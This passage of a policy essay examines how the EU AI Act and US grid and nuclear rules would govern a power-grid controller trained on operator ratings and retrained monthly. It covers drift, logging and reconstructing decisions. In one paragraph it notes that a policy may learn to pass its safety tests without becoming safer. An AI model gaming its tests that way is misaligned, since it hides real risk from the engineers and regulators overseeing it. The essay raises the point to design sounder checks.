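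The Act requires a controller that is switched off to come to a halt in a safe state, but the grid keeps running without it, and a line can be left overloaded if nothing takes over. A utility would need a tested fallback, perhaps the previous dispatch program, and operators with enough practice to take control.

*Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, also requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". It is also unclear what accuracy means for a controller. One easy measure is the share of operators' choices that its reward model predicts correctly, but a model could predict 95% of them and be wrong about every emergency. How often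 the controller breaks limits after simulated faults would be a more useful measure. The provider has to declare in the instructions whichever measures it uses.

Systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs. Nolte and colleagues give the example of film recommendations, which change what viewers like and therefore what the system recommends next. Something similar could happen with operators. Suppose operators rate 1,000 of a controller's plans a month, and 900 of them involve switching lines. Only 100 ratings then cover the alternatives. The operators also become used to switching and may begin to rate it more highly. Reserving 300 of the 1,000 ratings for plans that the controller did not propose would provide more information about the alternatives. Ratings from operators who don't work with the controller would help to detect whether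 familiarity has changed the others' preferences.

The rules on training data may matter more for preference feedback than any of these. A provider must examine whether its data are representative and state its assumptions about what they measure. This would be difficult to do honestly for approvals collected during an alarm flood, because many of the clicks measure how busy the operator was. The Act also requires protection against outsiders who tamper with training data. This does not cover an operator who misreports to promote a favourite plan, so a utility would have to deal with that through its data checks.

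### Changing an approved policy

For most kinds of high-risk AI, including grid controllers, the provider carries out the approval assessment itself, without an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* page calls this internal control. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

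The more plausible reading of the exception for changes determined in advance is that the provider must fix the boundaries of the change, including the data, the method and the tests that each new version has to pass. A strict reading would require the provider to know in advance what feedback operators will give. Because that is impossible, every retraining would need a new assessment, and the exception would be almost useless for systems that keep learning. No court has ruled on this.

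Other rules control changes quite differently:

| Rule | What triggers a review | Who decides | Could a policy change every month? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A change the first assessment did not plan for, which affects compliance or purpose | The provider | Yes, within boundaries set in advance |
| CIP-010, NERC's cybersecurity standard for changes | A change to software or settings on important control systems | The utility | Yes, with authorisation and security checks each time |
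| PRC-012, for automatic protective schemes | A change in how the scheme functions | The reliability coordinator | Hardly, if each review takes up to four months |
| 10 CFR 50.59, for US nuclear plants | A change to the plant described in its safety report | The plant, or the NRC if the change meets any of eight criteria | Only if separate protection limits what the policy can do |

CIP-010 has limited relevance because it doesn't cover the quality of control decisions. Its tests check whether a change has weakened the system's cybersecurity, for instance by opening a network connection, so a retrained policy could pass them all and then overload a line.

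The nuclear rule does cover the effects of a change. Under one of its criteria, a plant needs the NRC's permission before making a change that could cause a malfunction with a different result from any in the plant's safety analysis. An engineer replacing a pump can go through the ways it might fail, but nobody can list everything a newly trained policy might do. The practical solution is a separate device that keeps the plant within its analysed limits whatever the policy does. The argument for a safety layer on the grid is the same, except that a nuclear plant has to prove it in writing. A May 2025 executive order told the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so a plant should check the rule's current wording.

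### A controller retrained every month

Suppose a European grid company builds a controller that switches lines by itself and puts it into service in January 2028. Each month, 20 operators rate 50 plans each in a simulator, and engineers retrain the policy on the 1,000 new ratings. The company has the duties of a provider because it both builds and uses the system.

Before January, it would need to write down roughly the following:

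1. **What may change.** Retraining may alter the reward model and the policy. It may not alter the measurements they receive, the list of permitted actions or the limits in the safety layer.
2. **Where ratings come from.** Certified operators give them individually, in the simulator, with the results of N-1 tests on display.
3. **What each version must pass.** The company might require no breach in 3,000 simulated emergencies, which would show with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 1 in 1,000 for emergencies of that kind.
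4. **How to go back.** The previous version stays ready, and operators know which version is running.

The February and March versions pass and replace their predecessors without a new assessment. In April the company connects a large battery, and operators start rating plans that use it. Charging the battery is a new action, so the boundaries no longer cover the change, and the company should assess the controller again.

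The wording of the third item matters because a fixed ceiling on average line loading prevents gradual drift. If the company instead compared each version only with the one before and allowed loading to rise by one percentage point each time, every version could pass and loading could still be 12 points higher after a year. Engineers should also keep the simulated emergencies used for testing out of training and replace some of them each month. Otherwise the policy may learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

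Frequent updates also create more chances to install a harmful one. If one update in ten is harmful and the tests catch 95% of the harmful ones, monthly updating carries a 0.5% chance of installing a harmful version each month, or about 6% over a year and 26% over five years. Retraining twice a year would cut the five-year risk to about 5%, if the size of an update didn't affect how dangerous it was. Changes in operators' aims over a month probably aren't large enough to justify the added risk, although new equipment will sometimes justify it.

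If the company had bought the controller from a supplier, the supplier's documentation would set the limits on retraining. A utility that retrained the controller beyond those limits could become the provider and take over the supplier's duties. Few utilities have the staff for those duties, so contracts would need to specify who may retrain the controller and who tests the result.

A controller put into service a month before the deadline of 2 December 2027 might lose its exemption with its first new version. Systems already in service on that date remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, except that providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification, and a controller installed in 2027 would have had no first assessment in which to plan its retraining. A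 company could still argue that monthly retraining does not change the design.

### Reconstructing a decision

After a blackout, investigators need to find out what the controller did and why, which may not currently be possible for many AI systems. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks that most utilities could not work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, how it had acted or why. This is one person's estimate, not a survey result. Reconstruction is difficult because, as *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains, an AI system's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on a model that may not give the same answer twice. Losing any of these can make a decision impossible to reproduce.

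The organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision also often lacks the evidence it needs to do so, as Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*. A utility that rents a controller from a supplier might have the grid measurements, while the supplier has the policy and the ratings.

High-risk AI systems in the EU must record events automatically, and both providers and users must keep these logs for at least six months. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. NERC's operating standard has long required companies to keep operator logs and voice recordings for 90 days. The periods for keeping logs are short for a controller that learns. If careless ratings in January cause a failure in August, logs kept for only six months will not cover January.

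To reconstruct one decision, a utility would need the measurements and their quality flags, the forecasts, the policy version, the actions that passed the safety check with their scores, and what the operator did next. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 52,000 decisions in six months. At one megabyte each, the records would take up 52 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, so storage cost doesn't justify failing to keep them. For each version, the utility should also keep the ratings, what each operator saw on screen, the simulator, the training program and the test results.

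With these records, engineers can rerun the decision and change one input at a time. They might find that the controller would have waited if the line had been at 92% instead of 97%. To find out why the controller gave waiting so little weight, they could retrain it without the April ratings and see whether the choice changes. These tests explain the decision more reliably than the software's own description of its reasons. The Act gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but it excludes systems that run critical infrastructure, so customers who lost power could not demand one under it.

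On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of all their AI systems (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The utilities must also disclose their policies, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. They must file further reports twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

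The order defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The inventories would therefore almost certainly include a preference-trained controller, and might include conventional dispatch software. The uses described so far in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) are more modest: facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The inventories should show whether any New York utility lets AI act on the grid. However, the review under the order covers documents, so a company with excellent procedures could do well even if its controller is badly trained.

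Britain also relies on guidance. In 2025, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI, covering governance, risk and staff competence. It created no new legal duties, and companies remain bound by their licences and by existing safety and cybersecurity law. A British utility could cite the guidance to show that it had acted reasonably, but following it does not oblige anyone to approve the utility's controller.

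### Do the rules block too much or too little?

People in the industry worry that rules will keep useful automation out of control rooms. Khan writes that "caution cannot be paralysis", and the EU concedes in its amendment that the AI Act had created a heavier compliance burden than expected. A four-month review for each change to a protective scheme would rule out frequent retraining. Delaying a better policy from this summer until winter could allow overloads that the policy could have prevented.

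The rules don't explain why preference-trained controllers are missing from control rooms. North American standards already allow automatic action, and the EU's duties, which do not start for another year, will probably exclude much of the software that optimises costs. Whatever the law allowed, there is too little evidence that such controllers work for a careful utility to install one, so the rules would become an obstacle only once a controller was worth approving.

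The stronger criticism is that the Act demands too little. A preference-trained dispatch controller that its provider describes as an optimiser could enter service in the EU without any assessment under the Act. According to the Act's text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a provider that claims an exemption for a listed use must document its reasons. If the controller is not a safety component, it isn't a listed use, so the provider doesn't even have to do that. A high-risk controller would be assessed by its own provider, against an accuracy standard with no numerical threshold.

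Defenders of this approach can reply that grid companies remain responsible for the result. TOP-001 requires transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and to act when it exceeds its limits, whatever the cause. Companies also have good commercial reasons to install software that works. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission considered this argument when it drafted the Act, but decided that rules were still necessary to make substandard companies improve.

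The reply works well for errors that show up quickly, since a controller that overloads lines every week will soon be switched off. It works badly for a controller that saves money every day but leaves too little margin for a failure that happens once in ten years, because neither the company nor its regulator will see anything wrong until that failure happens. Preference feedback makes such a controller more likely, since operators who never saw the failure may have rated the thin margins highly.

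Regulators could fix much of this by requiring an outside review before a learned controller gets authority to switch lines or change generation by itself, whatever its provider calls it. The review would cover the safety layer, the boundaries for retraining and a set of simulated faults, including frozen meters and alarms that fail to sound. The company could then retrain the controller every month within those boundaries, and would need a new review only to give it more authority.
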